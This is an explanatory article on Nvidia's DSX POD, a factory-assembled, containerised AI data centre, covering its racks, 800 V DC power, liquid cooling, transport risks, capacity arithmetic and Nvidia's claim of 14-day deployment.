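# Nvidia DSX POD: factory-built modular AI data centers

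## What Nvidia announced in Berlin and the terms needed to follow it

Nvidia DSX POD is a design for an AI data center shipped in containers. It comes from Nvidia, the American company that designs chips for AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Partner companies are to build the containers, install the computers, test everything together at the factory and ship the result to a prepared site, where foundations, power, cooling connections and network links are ready. Nvidia announced the design on 21 October 2026 in Berlin at GTC, its conference for developers and investors. Jensen Huang, the company's founder and chief executive, presented it the same day to some 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists in the city's Tempodrom auditorium, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026).

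DSX POD is a reference design, a tested set of specifications that other companies follow to build their own products, according to a technical post on the day of the launch (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia's engineers worked on the layout of the racks, the loads on the structure, the power, cooling and cabling, the access for repairs and the tests. Its partners manufacture the containers, adapt them to a region or a customer, deploy them and support them afterwards. More than a dozen companies, including Dell and Foxconn, have signed up to do so, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA DSX POD* (2026), which summarizes the press release *NVIDIA Introduces DSX POD AI Factories to Accelerate Europe's Infrastructure Deployment*. Customers will therefore buy a finished POD from one of these companies rather than from Nvidia, a distinction that some early coverage blurs. The Associated Press, which misprinted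 the name as "DSK Pod", described a ready-made computing center that arrives in a box like a shipping container, and a customer may well experience it that way. Because each manufacturer builds its own version, a good result from one company's POD will not automatically hold for another's.

### Chips, racks, tokens and megawatts

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first made GPUs to draw images on a screen, and AI models need the same kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's 2026 generation is the Rubin GPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, each one has 336 billion transistors and 288 gigabytes of fast memory, and performs 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion operations a second, during inference. Inference is running a trained model to get answers from it, while training is the earlier, separate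 work of making the model.

Nvidia now designs whole racks, the tall cabinets that hold computers, as single machines. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 uses a fast link called NVLink to join 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs (the general-purpose processors that work alongside the GPUs), according to the unofficial wiki page *NVIDIA Vera Rubin POD*. This much hardware in one cabinet gives off more heat than moving air can easily carry away, so liquid runs through the rack to cool it. Installers therefore have to connect plumbing as well as power and data cables, and a fault in any of them can stop the machine. Much of the argument for factory assembly is based on the difficulty of this installation work.

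A token is the small unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces. A short English word is often one token, and a long one several. Nvidia measures a data center's output in tokens and calls a data center built to train and run AI models an "AI factory". The term is also a sales argument, because if tokens are the product, a half-finished building earns nothing and each day cut from the schedule adds a day of revenue. Huang made this point in the launch statement, quoted in *Nvidia’s Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026): "An AI factory creates value when it starts producing tokens".

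Builders usually give the size of an AI data center in megawatts, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Both measure the rate at which equipment uses electricity. The computing load is the power used by the computers themselves, excluding pumps, fans and other building equipment. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Says DSX Can Expand Europe’s AI Capacity Within Power Limits* (2026) describes a test at a data center in Iceland run by Nscale, a cloud company, where the conventional setup ran 140 GPUs within a power budget of 264.4 kilowatts. At that ratio, one megawatt would power about 530 GPUs. The ratio varies with the chip model and how much spare power the operator keeps in reserve, so it is useful only for order-of-magnitude estimates.

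### The order of work in a conventional build

NVIDIA's post describes the usual sequence for building a data center. A team selects a site, then engineers design the power and cooling for the machines and lay out the data center around them. Next, the team installs the racks and cables. It then tests the network and the cluster (the racks working as one computer) in stages before opening the service to users. The industry calls this testing commissioning. It matters because one bad cable, a valve that passes too little coolant, or a software setting that differs from a neighboring rack's can make a rack that works alone fail as part of a cluster.

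Each step needs specialists, and most depend on an earlier one. Technicians cannot test a cluster until it has power, and a late cooling loop delays racks that arrived on time. *黄仁勋怒批欧洲* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports Huang's estimate that a one-gigawatt data center that opens three months late forgoes $10 billion. That is roughly $110,000 per megawatt per day. This is a chip seller's estimate of what his customers could earn, and it assumes they could sell every token the site can produce.

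With DSX POD, factory workers install the racks in a container, connect the cables and coolant lines, and test the unit while a different crew prepares the site. In a conventional build, these jobs happen one after the other. After transport, the site crew connects the containers to the power, cooling and network links already in place and brings the system online. Nvidia says this can cut the time spent at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026). Huang spoke on stage of going from months to days, but wrote "months to weeks" in his statement. Neither version includes the time needed to find a site, obtain power for it and pour the foundations.

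Nvidia acknowledges in its post that modular and prefabricated data centers already exist. It says the difficulty lies in the equipment, because the mechanical, electrical, thermal and network properties of a rack-scale AI system must all stay within specification in the factory, in transit, during installation and in daily use. A container of ordinary servers can tolerate larger deviations. Nvidia still considers conventional construction an important option and recommends DSX POD for large deployments where a predictable schedule, repeatable work and less on-site labor matter most.

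### How DSX reached this point

DSX is Nvidia's overall platform of designs and software for building and running AI factories, and DSX POD is one way to implement it. Nvidia first used the name in October 2025, when it introduced the Omniverse DSX blueprint. Omniverse is Nvidia's simulation software, and the blueprint was largely a method for planning sites on a computer before building them. Nvidia's launch post named Siemens, Cadence and other companies that were building digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a facility that engineers can test before construction. The blueprint was aimed at sites of several gigawatts. It also included prefabricated modules, so the idea of moving construction work into factories is at least a year older than the Berlin announcement.

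In March 2026 Nvidia released the Vera Rubin DSX AI Factory reference design, which tied the work to a particular generation of computers. It covers the computers, Ethernet network and storage, and includes documentation on designing, building and operating the power, cooling and control systems, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia releases Vera Rubin DSX AI factory design with broad support*. A company that followed it could still put up an ordinary building. In May Nvidia launched DSX as a full platform, with reference designs, simulation, infrastructure software and facility equipment under one name. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists large server makers that were adopting it to bring Vera Rubin data centers into service faster.

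On 8 October 2026, two weeks before Berlin, *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a smaller step, a program under which Nvidia sets technical requirements for other firms' battery storage and liquid cooling systems and qualifies the products that meet them. Manufacturers that assemble data centers from many suppliers' parts need to know beforehand that the parts fit together.

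Nvidia describes DSX POD as the next stage in a progression from chips and boards to complete racks and then to large reference architectures. At each stage, the company has specified more of what surrounds its chips, leaving customers with less to work out and fewer decisions to make. This suits buyers in a hurry better than those who want to mix suppliers.

### DSX POD and the Vera Rubin POD

Nvidia gave a very similar name to a different product seven months earlier, in March 2026. The Vera Rubin POD is a group of 40 racks that work together as one very large computer. Sixteen of them are NVL72 racks, which together contain 1,152 Rubin GPUs. TechInformed's *nvidia turns rubin into a full ai factory pitch* lists the four types that make up the other 24: racks of Vera CPUs, racks of Groq 3 inference chips, storage racks and network racks. Nvidia rates the whole group at 60 exaflops, which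 is close to the 57.6 exaflops that 1,152 GPUs provide at 50 petaflops each.

The Vera Rubin POD design specifies which racks a customer needs and how they connect, and the customer can set them up in a conventional hall. DSX POD also includes the structure around the racks and the equipment that powers and cools them. ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026), citing the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, describes a DSX POD configuration that is smaller than the Vera Rubin POD, with seven NVL72 racks (504 GPUs) and their network, cooling and electrical equipment. "POD" in a headline can mean either product. The 60-exaflop figure is for the 40-rack Vera Rubin POD, and the 14-day figure is for DSX POD's containers.

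### Why Nvidia launched it in Europe

The Associated Press, in its report on the keynote, put Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5% and the United States' share at 75%. It gave no source, but the figures probably come from the research group Epoch AI. 虎嗅网 reproduces a chart of Epoch AI data, current to May 2025, in which the United States has about three quarters of the world's high-end capacity and China, in second place, has 15%. According to the same article, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, used nearly identical numbers in the *Financial Times*: under 5% for the European Union and 75% for the United States. If the Associated Press drew on the same data, its figures were some 17 months old at the time of the speech, and they may describe the European Union, which excludes Britain and Norway. The gap is fifteenfold, so it would still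 be large even if the figures were off by a good deal.

Huang had spent the preceding days drawing attention to this gap. Euronews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns Germany is falling behind in AI race* (2026) appeared two days before the keynote, and Basu (2026), in *I am giving you money!*, described him crossing Europe with a multibillion-dollar checkbook and urging every country to build its own AI. Tsai (2026), in *Nvidia DSX POD challenges traditional AI data center construction*, reports Nvidia's argument that Europe must produce AI as well as consume it. Tsai puts the company's commitments to the European technology sector at nearly $10 billion, including a recent $2 billion. Huang told the Berlin audience that Nvidia had already invested $10 billion in European startups and partners over the past year. "Committed" is more cautious than "invested", since a company can commit money well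 before paying it out.

Nvidia has a clear commercial motive, since Europe is rich but has few AI data centers and could buy many more of its chips. A design that shortens installation also helps Nvidia sell to customers who think they are too late. European AI companies do report a shortage of computing power. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, the president of General Catalyst, which invests in AI companies, told the Associated Press that "the big bottleneck is compute". But slow installation is only one possible cause. Huxiu's article blames long waits for grid connections, regulation and a lack of investment capital, which a container that installs faster would not fix.

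Nvidia intends the design for use everywhere, not just in Europe, and aims for partners to begin deliveries worldwide in early 2027. Most reports of the launch give that date and the 14-day figure, and several add a promise of up to 30% less power. The power claim concerns DSX MaxLPS, Nvidia software that shifts power among GPUs to get more output from a fixed supply. MaxLPS is part of the wider DSX platform, so any saving would come from the software, not the container.

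| Claim | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Installation at a prepared site takes as little as 14 days, down from six months | Nvidia's press release, as EconoTimes and 24/7 Wall St. report it | Nvidia's own estimate, made before the first planned deliveries |
| DSX MaxLPS yields the same number of tokens with up to 30% less power | Nvidia, as Patrizio and EconoTimes report it | Company claim; the Nscale test measured something else, the extra output within a fixed power budget |
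| Partners start worldwide deliveries in early 2027 | Nvidia's press release, as EconoTimes and 24/7 Wall St. report it | Target date |

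## What the published design puts inside a container

A DSX POD has seven Vera Rubin NVL72 racks at its core, according to ServerNews and Kerravala's *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product* (2026). Both specify the rack model, so none of the seven is a storage or network cabinet. The POD therefore has 504 GPUs, 252 Vera CPUs and about 145 terabytes of GPU memory. At Nvidia's rating of 50 petaflops per GPU, it would deliver about 25 exaflops for inference.

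The figure of seven racks per container comes from the press, but it is close to the group sizes that Nvidia and a partner publish. NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, which describes a campus of permanent buildings, puts at most eight GPU racks in a row. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a product page from one of the DSX POD partners, also offers the racks in groups of eight. A container with seven racks would have one fewer, possibly because it also has to fit equipment that a building would keep in another room.

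It is less certain that the seven racks share one container. Kerravala counts racks per pod, and a pod could in principle be more than one box. The other descriptions suggest a single box. The Associated Press reports that the pod arrives in one box, and ServerNews cites an Nvidia spokesperson who described a fully assembled and tested container system, with its pipes already in place, as a building block for larger AI factories. Seven racks would fit in a standard 40-foot shipping container, which is about 12 meters long inside. Each rack is about 60 centimeters wide, so seven side by side take up a little over 4 meters. The calculations below assume one container per pod.

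Foxconn, which NVIDIA says will build the first containers in Houston, has already exhibited one at its Hon Hai Tech Day. DIGITIMES's *Foxconn extends AI strategy to data center system integration* (2026) lists the container's contents as computing racks, network equipment, power distribution and liquid cooling. This matches the other accounts, although the exhibited container may not have been a working one.

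### Racks, links and storage

Each NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine trays of NVLink switches that let any GPU in the rack exchange data with any other. Inside the compute trays, a printed circuit board now carries signals that used to run through cables. NVIDIA says it made this change to speed up assembly and make servicing easier.

A POD needs "scale-up" links within each rack and "scale-out" links between racks. The scale-up links use NVLink over copper, which is cheap and uses little power but can carry NVLink's fast signals only a meter or two. The scale-out links use network protocols such as Ethernet or InfiniBand and run over longer distances, often through glass fiber. A large training job needs both because it spreads one model over many racks and the GPUs have to swap intermediate results constantly.

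Kerravala says each pod contains roughly 20 kilometers of NVLink copper cable and 17 kilometers of cable for the scale-out network. The 17-kilometer figure circulates by itself, but it covers less than half of the total of about 37 kilometers. Both lengths come from one analyst's account of the launch. The copper figure works out to about 2.9 kilometers per rack, close to the roughly two miles (3.2 kilometers) of NVLink cable that Huang said in 2024 was in the first NVL72. This is also indirect evidence that all seven racks are NVL72s, because a storage or network rack would not have this NVLink cabling.

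Scale-out cabling accounts for most of the labor that the factory takes over. The NVLink copper comes as part of the rack, so installers don't have to lay it even in a conventional building. But someone has to run each scale-out cable from a rack to a switch, label it and plug in both ends. If the average cable in a container is 5 to 10 meters long, 17 kilometers of cabling amounts to between 1,700 and 3,400 cables and twice as many plugs. A single swapped pair can slow a training job without stopping it, which makes the mistake hard to find.

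Storage is the least clear item on the list. Nvidia says the reference design sets requirements for it, but neither ServerNews nor DIGITIMES lists it among the container's contents. In Nvidia's campus design, all the halls share fast storage in a central area that also holds the control computers and external links. Nvidia describes the 40-rack Vera Rubin POD as having dedicated storage racks. Seven NVL72 racks do not include any, so a buyer would probably need another container or a nearby building for the storage that the GPUs need to load models and read training data.

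### Why the container takes in 800 volts

The spokesperson cited by ServerNews said the container has a standardized 800-volt direct current (DC) input. Direct current flows one way, while the alternating current (AC) of the public grid reverses direction 100 or 120 times a second. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes the DSX reference designs as a route from today's AC buildings, through mixed systems, to sites that run entirely on 800 V DC.

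Power is voltage multiplied by current, so at a higher voltage the same power needs less current. A rack that uses 200 kilowatts takes 250 amperes at 800 volts. At 50 volts, roughly the level at which racks of this kind distribute power internally, it takes 4,000 amperes. The heat lost in a conductor equals its resistance times the square of the current. A conductor with a resistance of one thousandth of an ohm would lose about 63 watts at 800 volts but 16 kilowatts, or 8% of the rack's power, at 50 volts. Thicker copper reduces the loss, but it costs more and takes up space, which is limited in a container.

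Data centers already distribute AC at 415 or 480 volts, so 800 V DC offers a smaller gain over existing distribution than over 50 volts, which nobody would use to carry power across a data center. A 200-kilowatt load on a 480-volt three-phase supply draws about 240 amperes in each of three conductors. At 800 V DC, it draws 250 amperes in each of two. The current per conductor is nearly the same, but DC needs one fewer conductor, which saves about 30% of the copper. If the conductors are the same thickness, the resistive loss falls by 28%. NVIDIA also lists higher efficiency and lower material use as advantages of 800 V DC, and points out that electric vehicles and solar plants already use it.

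Much of the remaining benefit comes from removing conversions. In a typical AC data center, a transformer lowers the grid voltage, a backup system converts the current to DC to charge batteries and then back to AC, and power supplies in each rack convert it to DC again. As an illustration, if each stage passes on 98% of the power it receives, four stages deliver 92% and two deliver 96%, a difference of nearly 4 megawatts on a 100-megawatt site. The actual saving depends on the equipment a DSX POD replaces, since some modern backup systems already bypass the double conversion in normal use.

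Inside the container, the voltage has to come down in steps. A converter first lowers it from 800 volts to roughly 50 for the busbar, a thick copper bar down the back of the rack that the trays plug into. Circuits on the trays lower it again, and a last set beside each processor brings it below one volt. That final step has to happen very close to the chip, because a GPU that uses 2 kilowatts at just under a volt draws more than 2,000 amperes. Partners could put the 800-volt converters in the racks or in a separate cabinet next to them, and the choice affects the floor plan and repairs.

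The busbar carries thousands of amperes and gets hot. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What's Next for Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories* describes a liquid-cooled busbar and 20 times more energy storage in the Vera Rubin rack. (The article uses the rack's earlier name, NVL144, which counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately.) Thousands of GPUs tend to start and finish each calculation step together, so their power demand jumps up and down many times a minute. The small energy store in the rack evens out the fastest of these jumps before they reach the site's supply.

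The container takes 800 V DC, but the grid supplies AC, so the site needs a rectifier outside the container to convert it. A buyer therefore cannot connect a POD directly to the supply in an ordinary 480-volt data center. Nvidia's campus design takes power from transmission lines above 100,000 volts and distributes it around the site at 34,500 volts AC. A site built this way would need a transformer and a rectifier between its own network and each group of containers, plus switches made for DC. These switches are harder to build because DC sustains the arc that forms when a contact opens, while AC helps put it out by dropping to zero at every reversal.

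Nvidia has a longer-term reason to standardize on 800 volts. Its later Kyber rack, which SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as the basis for clusters of 576 GPUs, also uses 800 V DC. Customers who install the rectifiers now might keep them when they replace the first containers, provided that the supply is large enough for the newer racks, which draw more power. Reusing the rectifiers would add to the benefit of lower wiring losses.

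### How water at 45 °C cools a chip

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the cooling system of a 200-kilowatt rack has to remove 200 kilowatts. In an NVL72, the heat passes from the chips into cold plates, which are metal blocks with narrow channels for liquid. The liquid flows in a closed loop to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger, where it warms a second loop of water without mixing with it. That water carries the heat to dry coolers, where fans blow outdoor air over finned tubes to cool the water before it returns to the CDU. Newtalk's *黃仁勳柏林GTC推貨櫃式資料中心 看好實體AI潛力* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency, confirms that the DSX platform combines closed liquid loops with dry coolers.

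Two loops are useful because dirt can clog the narrow channels in a cold plate. The CDU lets the operator use clean, treated liquid near the chips and ordinary facility water outdoors. It also limits how much liquid a leak can spill.

Nvidia designs the system for liquid at 45 °C, which is still much cooler than a working GPU. Dry coolers can release heat only when the outside air is cooler than the liquid, so warmer liquid lets them work in hotter weather. A site using liquid at 20 °C would need refrigeration on summer days, but liquid at 45 °C can still lose heat to outside air at 35 °C. Each heat exchanger uses up some of that 10-degree difference, however, so the margin in a very hot climate is narrower than it looks.

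Nvidia's campus design calls for a liquid flow of at least 1.5 liters a minute for every kilowatt. At that rate, water entering a rack at 45 °C leaves at about 55 °C, a rise of just under 10 °C. A 200-kilowatt rack needs 300 liters a minute, and seven need 2,100, enough to fill a bathtub every four or five seconds. If the container follows the campus figure, its pipes have to carry that much continuously through a space where people also need to work.

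The dry coolers have to stay outside because they need large amounts of fresh air. The facility loop's pumps and pipes have to stay outside too. The CDU could go inside or outside the container. ServerNews and DIGITIMES both place cooling equipment inside, and a CDU there would let the factory test the whole inner loop before shipment. The drawback is that a spare CDU in the container would serve only seven racks. On Nvidia's campus, large groups of CDUs share pipes, and each group has one spare so that technicians can service a unit while the rest keep working.

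Some sites will still need chillers, the large refrigeration machines that warm-water cooling is meant to make less necessary. Nvidia claims the 45 °C design avoids "full mechanical chilling", and its campus has chillers in both utility buildings, partly because some equipment, including parts of the network, still needs air much cooler than 45 °C. The NVL72 compute trays are entirely liquid-cooled, but a container also holds other hardware and people work inside it, so it will need at least some air conditioning.

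The container also depends on the site during a power failure. On Nvidia's campus, the cooling plant for the GPUs has no battery backup, so the water in the loop absorbs the heat until the generators start. The amount of water determines how much time the operator has. If seven racks kept producing 1.4 megawatts, they would warm 10,000 liters by one degree every 30 seconds, or 10 degrees in five minutes. A container can hold only a small part of that volume, so most of the water has to be in the pipes and tanks outside.

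### What makes the racks hard to ship

A DSX POD ships with its NVL72 trays installed and their power, liquid and data connections already made. This saves work at the site, but it also means that everything has to survive the trip together. Servers are usually shipped in separate boxes padded with foam, and the buyer can replace one that arrives broken while the others keep running. The trays in an NVL72 depend much more on one another.

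A standard 40-foot container can probably carry the total weight. A rack of the first NVL72 generation weighed about 1.36 metric tons, so seven weigh about 9.5 tons. The container can hold about 26 tons, which leaves capacity for the other equipment and for heavier racks. But each rack stands on about two thirds of a square meter, so the floor under it has to bear about two tons per square meter, and briefly more when a truck hits a pothole. Racks are also tall and narrow, so they sway unless the builder braces them at the top.

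Movement affects the connectors first. As a tray slides into the rack, it meets the busbar, the coolant pipes and the NVLink connectors at the same time, within small tolerances. A container bends slightly when a crane lifts it by the corners. If the racks bend with it, a plug can move by a fraction of a millimeter and appear to work until heavy traffic causes the link to drop data. Inspectors cannot see this damage, so crews have to retest the cluster at the destination even if it passed in the factory.

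Leaks are a risk for similar reasons. With one inlet and one outlet coupling per tray, a rack of 27 trays has 54 couplings, and seven racks have 378. Vibration can loosen them or wear their seals. The manufacturer also has to decide whether to ship the loops full or empty. Full loops are ready sooner, but the liquid adds weight and can freeze on a winter crossing if it contains too little antifreeze. If the loops ship empty, the crew has to fill them at the site and remove the air, because a trapped bubble can leave a chip without cooling.

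NVIDIA's launch post lists engineering work, from structural loading to service access, that covers the main hazards. To judge the result, a buyer would want figures for how hard a shock a loaded rack can take, how far the container may tilt, what temperatures it can withstand in transit, and how many units partners have test-shipped. A manufacturer will need the same figures to choose dampers and brief a shipping company.

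Nvidia replaced the cables inside its rack trays with a circuit board. This should help because the trays have fewer parts that can shake loose, although Nvidia made the change for other reasons. Nvidia says the cable-free trays make servicing three times faster, and that the Rubin platform monitors the health of its GPUs, CPUs and NVLink connections as they run. If the monitoring works well, technicians can replace a part before it fails.

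The claim of three times faster servicing is about the tray, but a technician in a container first has to reach it. A standard container is about 2.35 meters wide inside, and a rack is more than a meter deep. That leaves about 1.3 meters to divide between the front, where trays slide out, and the back, where the pipes and cables are. Designers can make more room with doors in the side walls or a wider box. The Associated Press describes the box as "shipping-container like", and such a box does not have to follow the standard dimensions. Still, a repair that takes ten minutes in a spacious hall could take much longer in a container, particularly if the technician has to open a wall in the rain.

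Engineers can check from a design document whether the input accepts 800 volts, the pipes carry enough liquid for the heat, and the racks fit through the door. They can't learn from it what share of racks will work after 1,000 kilometers by road or how long a repair will take, because both depend on how well a partner builds the container and how a crew handles it. The cost will also vary by partner. According to Kerravala, Huang estimated on stage that a one-gigawatt AI factory would cost about $50 billion. At that rate, 1.4 megawatts of capacity would cost about $70 million. A container alone should cost less because the estimate covers a whole AI factory, but a single truck would still carry tens of millions of dollars of equipment.

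### How many containers make 100 megawatts

According to ServerNews, Nvidia told Data Center Knowledge that the design is for organizations that want to bring hundreds of megawatts into service. If a rack uses 200 kilowatts, the seven racks in a container use 1.4 megawatts, so 100 megawatts of computing load requires 72 containers with about 36,300 GPUs in total.

The result depends heavily on the power per rack, and published figures for it differ. In Nvidia's campus design, the thermal design power, which is the amount of heat the cooling must be able to remove, ranges from 198 kilowatts for a cabinet called MGX Gen 1.1 to 330 kilowatts for the Vera Rubin NVL72. GIGABYTE lists the NVL72 at up to 240 kilowatts. Part of the gap may reflect different operating modes, or an allowance for short peaks that a building has to handle but a rack seldom reaches.

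| Power per rack | Basis | Power for seven racks | Containers for 100 MW | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 kW | Average in NVIDIA's 250 MW example campus | 1.09 MW | 92 | 46,400 |
| 200 kW | Round figure near the bottom of NVIDIA's range | 1.40 MW | 72 | 36,300 |
| 240 kW | GIGABYTE's maximum for an NVL72 | 1.68 MW | 60 | 30,200 |
| 330 kW | NVIDIA's design power for an NVL72 | 2.31 MW | 44 | 22,200 |

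The average of 156 kilowatts is the example campus's compute load of 240 megawatts divided by its 1,536 GPU racks. It is below even the lowest design power because the example has extra racks. A hall normally holds 18 of Nvidia's "scalable units", groups of 16 GPU racks with their supporting equipment, but each of the example's four halls has 24, the number Nvidia gives for halls that run the DSX MaxLPS software. The software relies on racks rarely all needing full power at the same moment. With 18 units per hall and the same power supply, the average would be 208 kilowatts, so 200 is a reasonable planning figure for a site that does not use the software. A buyer who wants every rack to be able to run at its full design power would need to plan for about 44 containers and accept fewer GPUs for the same electricity.

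A site with 72 containers also needs shared equipment. The containers hold 504 racks in total, or 31.5 of Nvidia's scalable units, and the campus network comes in fixed sizes, the nearest of which is 32 units. The network's central switches must be within 500 meters of cable from every hall so that the whole campus can work as one computer. A field of containers could easily meet that limit, but someone has to lay fiber between the containers, in addition to the 17 kilometers already inside each one.

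In the campus example, the central network, the shared storage and their cooling use 22.8 megawatts on top of the 240 for computing, or 9.5% more. If containers need the same share, 100 megawatts of GPU racks would draw about 110 megawatts from the grid, not counting any losses in the transformers and rectifiers. Matching the campus's 110,592 GPUs would take 220 containers, and the central switches, storage and control computers would still need a building or containers of their own.

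## Nvidia's estimate of 14 days instead of six months

Nvidia says on its product page that the containers allow deployment "at prepared sites in as little as 14 days". At the launch, the company compared that with about six months for a conventional installation. Both figures are Nvidia's estimates. The 14-day figure is a best case, and the page gives no average or worst case.

### When the count starts and stops

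Nvidia and the press have described the 14 days slightly differently. In his keynote, Huang counted from the start of deployment to the first tokens, according to 郑 (2026) in *英伟达推出DSX POD，缩短数据中心部署时间*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. On 1 December, Nvidia named Foxconn as the first manufacturer. 第一财经's news item on that announcement, *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元，预计2027年初交付* (2026), gives the 14 days as the time from the arrival of the equipment to the end of deployment, provided that the customer's site is ready.

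The starting points are the same unless the container has to wait after delivery, for example a week for a crane. The end points could be further apart, because a container produces its first token when one rack answers one prompt, which may be days before all seven racks pass their tests. "Deployment time" here means the time from the start of installation at a prepared site to the first tokens, as in Huang's version.

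It is less clear what the six months cover. EconoTimes' *Foxconn Puts Factory Integration at Center of AI Infrastructure Push* (2026) attributes them only to "a conventional rollout". Six months is too short for everything Nvidia includes in a conventional build, which starts with choosing a site and designing its power and cooling. The figure more likely covers fitting out a hall that already has power and cooling. If so, the comparison leaves out one advantage of DSX POD, because its container also replaces the hall.

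The product page and launch coverage don't cite a project that took six months, a trial that took 14 days, or a day-by-day schedule. The 14-day figure can't have come from a customer's site, because partners plan their first deliveries for early 2027. The partners may have timed a rehearsal with a prototype. If so, publishing those timings would be more useful to buyers than the estimate.

Nvidia has made a similar promise before. In the reference architecture for its DGX SuperPOD, an earlier cluster design using H100 GPUs, Nvidia said that standard groups of servers cut deployment "from months to weeks". Huang used the same phrase for DSX POD in the statement that Patrizio quotes. If standard designs had already cut deployment to weeks, a conventional baseline of six months seems odd. The reason may be that liquid-cooled racks take longer to install than the air-cooled servers of the H100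 generation. But a buyer who already follows one of Nvidia's reference designs could save much less than five and a half months.

### The two sequences

In a conventional installation, the crew starts in a hall that has power and cooling but no computers. The work then runs roughly as follows:

1. Movers bring in the racks and bolt them down.
2. Electricians and pipefitters connect each rack, fill the coolant loops and look for leaks.
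3. Technicians run network cables between the racks, label them and check each link.
4. They switch the racks on, load the basic software and test each rack alone.
5. They join the racks into larger and larger groups and run test jobs on them.
6. The customer loads its own software and starts work.

In a large hall these steps overlap, because one crew can cable the first row while another bolts down the tenth. Some of the work also already happens off site. Nvidia's datasheet for the current DGX SuperPOD lists "off-site preparation" among its services, before physical deployment and testing on site (NVIDIA, 2026). An NVL72 also arrives at a conventional hall with most of its internal wiring done. DSX POD therefore extends a practice buyers already know.

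For a DSX POD, a factory crew does the first five steps for a container's seven racks while another crew prepares the site. When the container arrives, a crane sets it on its foundation and the site crew connects it. Technicians then repeat the tests that shipping could have invalidated and run those that need the rest of the site. After that, the customer loads its software and starts work.

According to DIGITIMES, Foxconn's factory stage consists of pre-building, electromechanical integration and pre-testing. The 14 days do not include the time these steps take.

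### What the whole project takes

Total time for a DSX POD depends on whichever finishes later, the site or the container:

**DSX POD total = the longer of (site preparation) and (factory work + shipping), + installation**

Factory work here includes waiting for parts and for a place on the production line. For a conventional build whose racks arrive by the time the hall is ready, the formula is simpler:

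**Conventional total = site preparation + installation**

Suppose site preparation takes 40 weeks, factory work 16 and shipping 3. These durations are invented for illustration; only the installation times, 2 weeks for the DSX POD and 26 for a conventional project, come from Nvidia. The container is ready after 19 weeks, but it can't be installed until the site is ready after 40, so the DSX POD project takes 42 weeks. The conventional project takes 66. In this example, the DSX POD cuts installation time by 92% and total project time by 36%.

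| Case (all figures in weeks) | Site preparation | Factory work and shipping | DSX POD total | Conventional total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 40 | 19 | 42 | 66 | 24 |
| Long wait for grid power | 100 | 19 | 102 | 126 | 24 |
| Container factory is behind | 40 | 48 | 50 | 66 | 16 |
| Container factory is far behind | 40 | 64 | 66 | 66 | 0 |

The buyer saves 24 weeks as long as the site takes longer than the factory. Once the factory takes longer, each further week of factory delay reduces the saving by a week. The last two rows assume that only containers are backlogged. A GPU shortage would delay both kinds of project.

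The example assumes the same site preparation for both projects, which probably understates DSX POD's advantage. A field of containers needs foundations, rectifiers, pipes and dry coolers, but no large hall. If leaving out the hall saved 10 weeks, the total in the base example would fall from 42 weeks to 32.

Working in parallel also requires the customer to commit earlier. In the base example, the customer has to order by week 21, when the site is only half finished, for the containers to arrive in week 40. If the site is three months late, containers holding tens of millions of dollars of equipment each sit in a yard. The standard connections offer some protection, because the owner could send the containers to another prepared site.

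### Which tests can happen before shipping

In its launch post NVIDIA says partners will complete "critical validation before shipment" and run functional tests on the assembled unit. A factory can check everything inside the container this way, but it cannot check connections that do not exist yet. A likely division of the work is this:

| Subject of the test | In the factory | At the site |
|---|---|---|
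| Coolant | Pressure test of the container's own pipes | The same test after the journey, and a first test of the joints to the site's pipes |
| Power | Converters and wiring, on the factory's 800 V supply | The site's rectifiers and safety switches, and a simulated power failure |
| GPUs and NVLink | Long runs at full load | A shorter repeat to find transport damage |
| Network | Links among the seven racks | First test of links to other containers, storage and the outside |
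| Training jobs | Up to 504 GPUs | Every GPU that will work on one job |

Full-load testing also requires the factory to supply each container under test with about 1.4 megawatts of power and the same amount of cooling. If a plant can test three containers at once and keeps each under load for three days, it can release one container a day. An order for 72 containers, roughly what 100 megawatts of computing requires, would then occupy the test bays for about ten weeks. Shorter tests would speed this up, but weak parts would be more likely to fail at the customer's site.

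The results of even a thorough factory test go out of date. In a post on cluster readiness published on 5 November, NVIDIA (2026) warns that one slow GPU can slow a training job spread over many machines, even when its node (the computer that contains it) passes basic health checks and looks busy. A cluster that passed at handover also changes as technicians replace nodes, update drivers and add capacity, so the original certificate no longer describes its condition. Each new container on a site is one of these changes.

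Nvidia's remedy is a free tool called the Cluster Readiness Engine. It runs communication tests and real training jobs and compares the results with thresholds the operator sets. When a group of nodes fails, the tool splits the group and tests the parts until it narrows the fault down to a few suspect nodes. A related program can keep new or repaired nodes out of service until they pass.

Engineers can find a single bad compute tray quickly by repeatedly splitting the trays in half and testing each half. This takes at most seven rounds for the 126 trays in a container, and at most 14 for the 9,072 trays of a 72-container site. The method works less well on a bad link between two containers, because each half may pass when tested alone. Seventy-two containers form 2,556 pairs, and none of the paths between them exists until the containers are on site, so engineers have to do this part of commissioning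 there.

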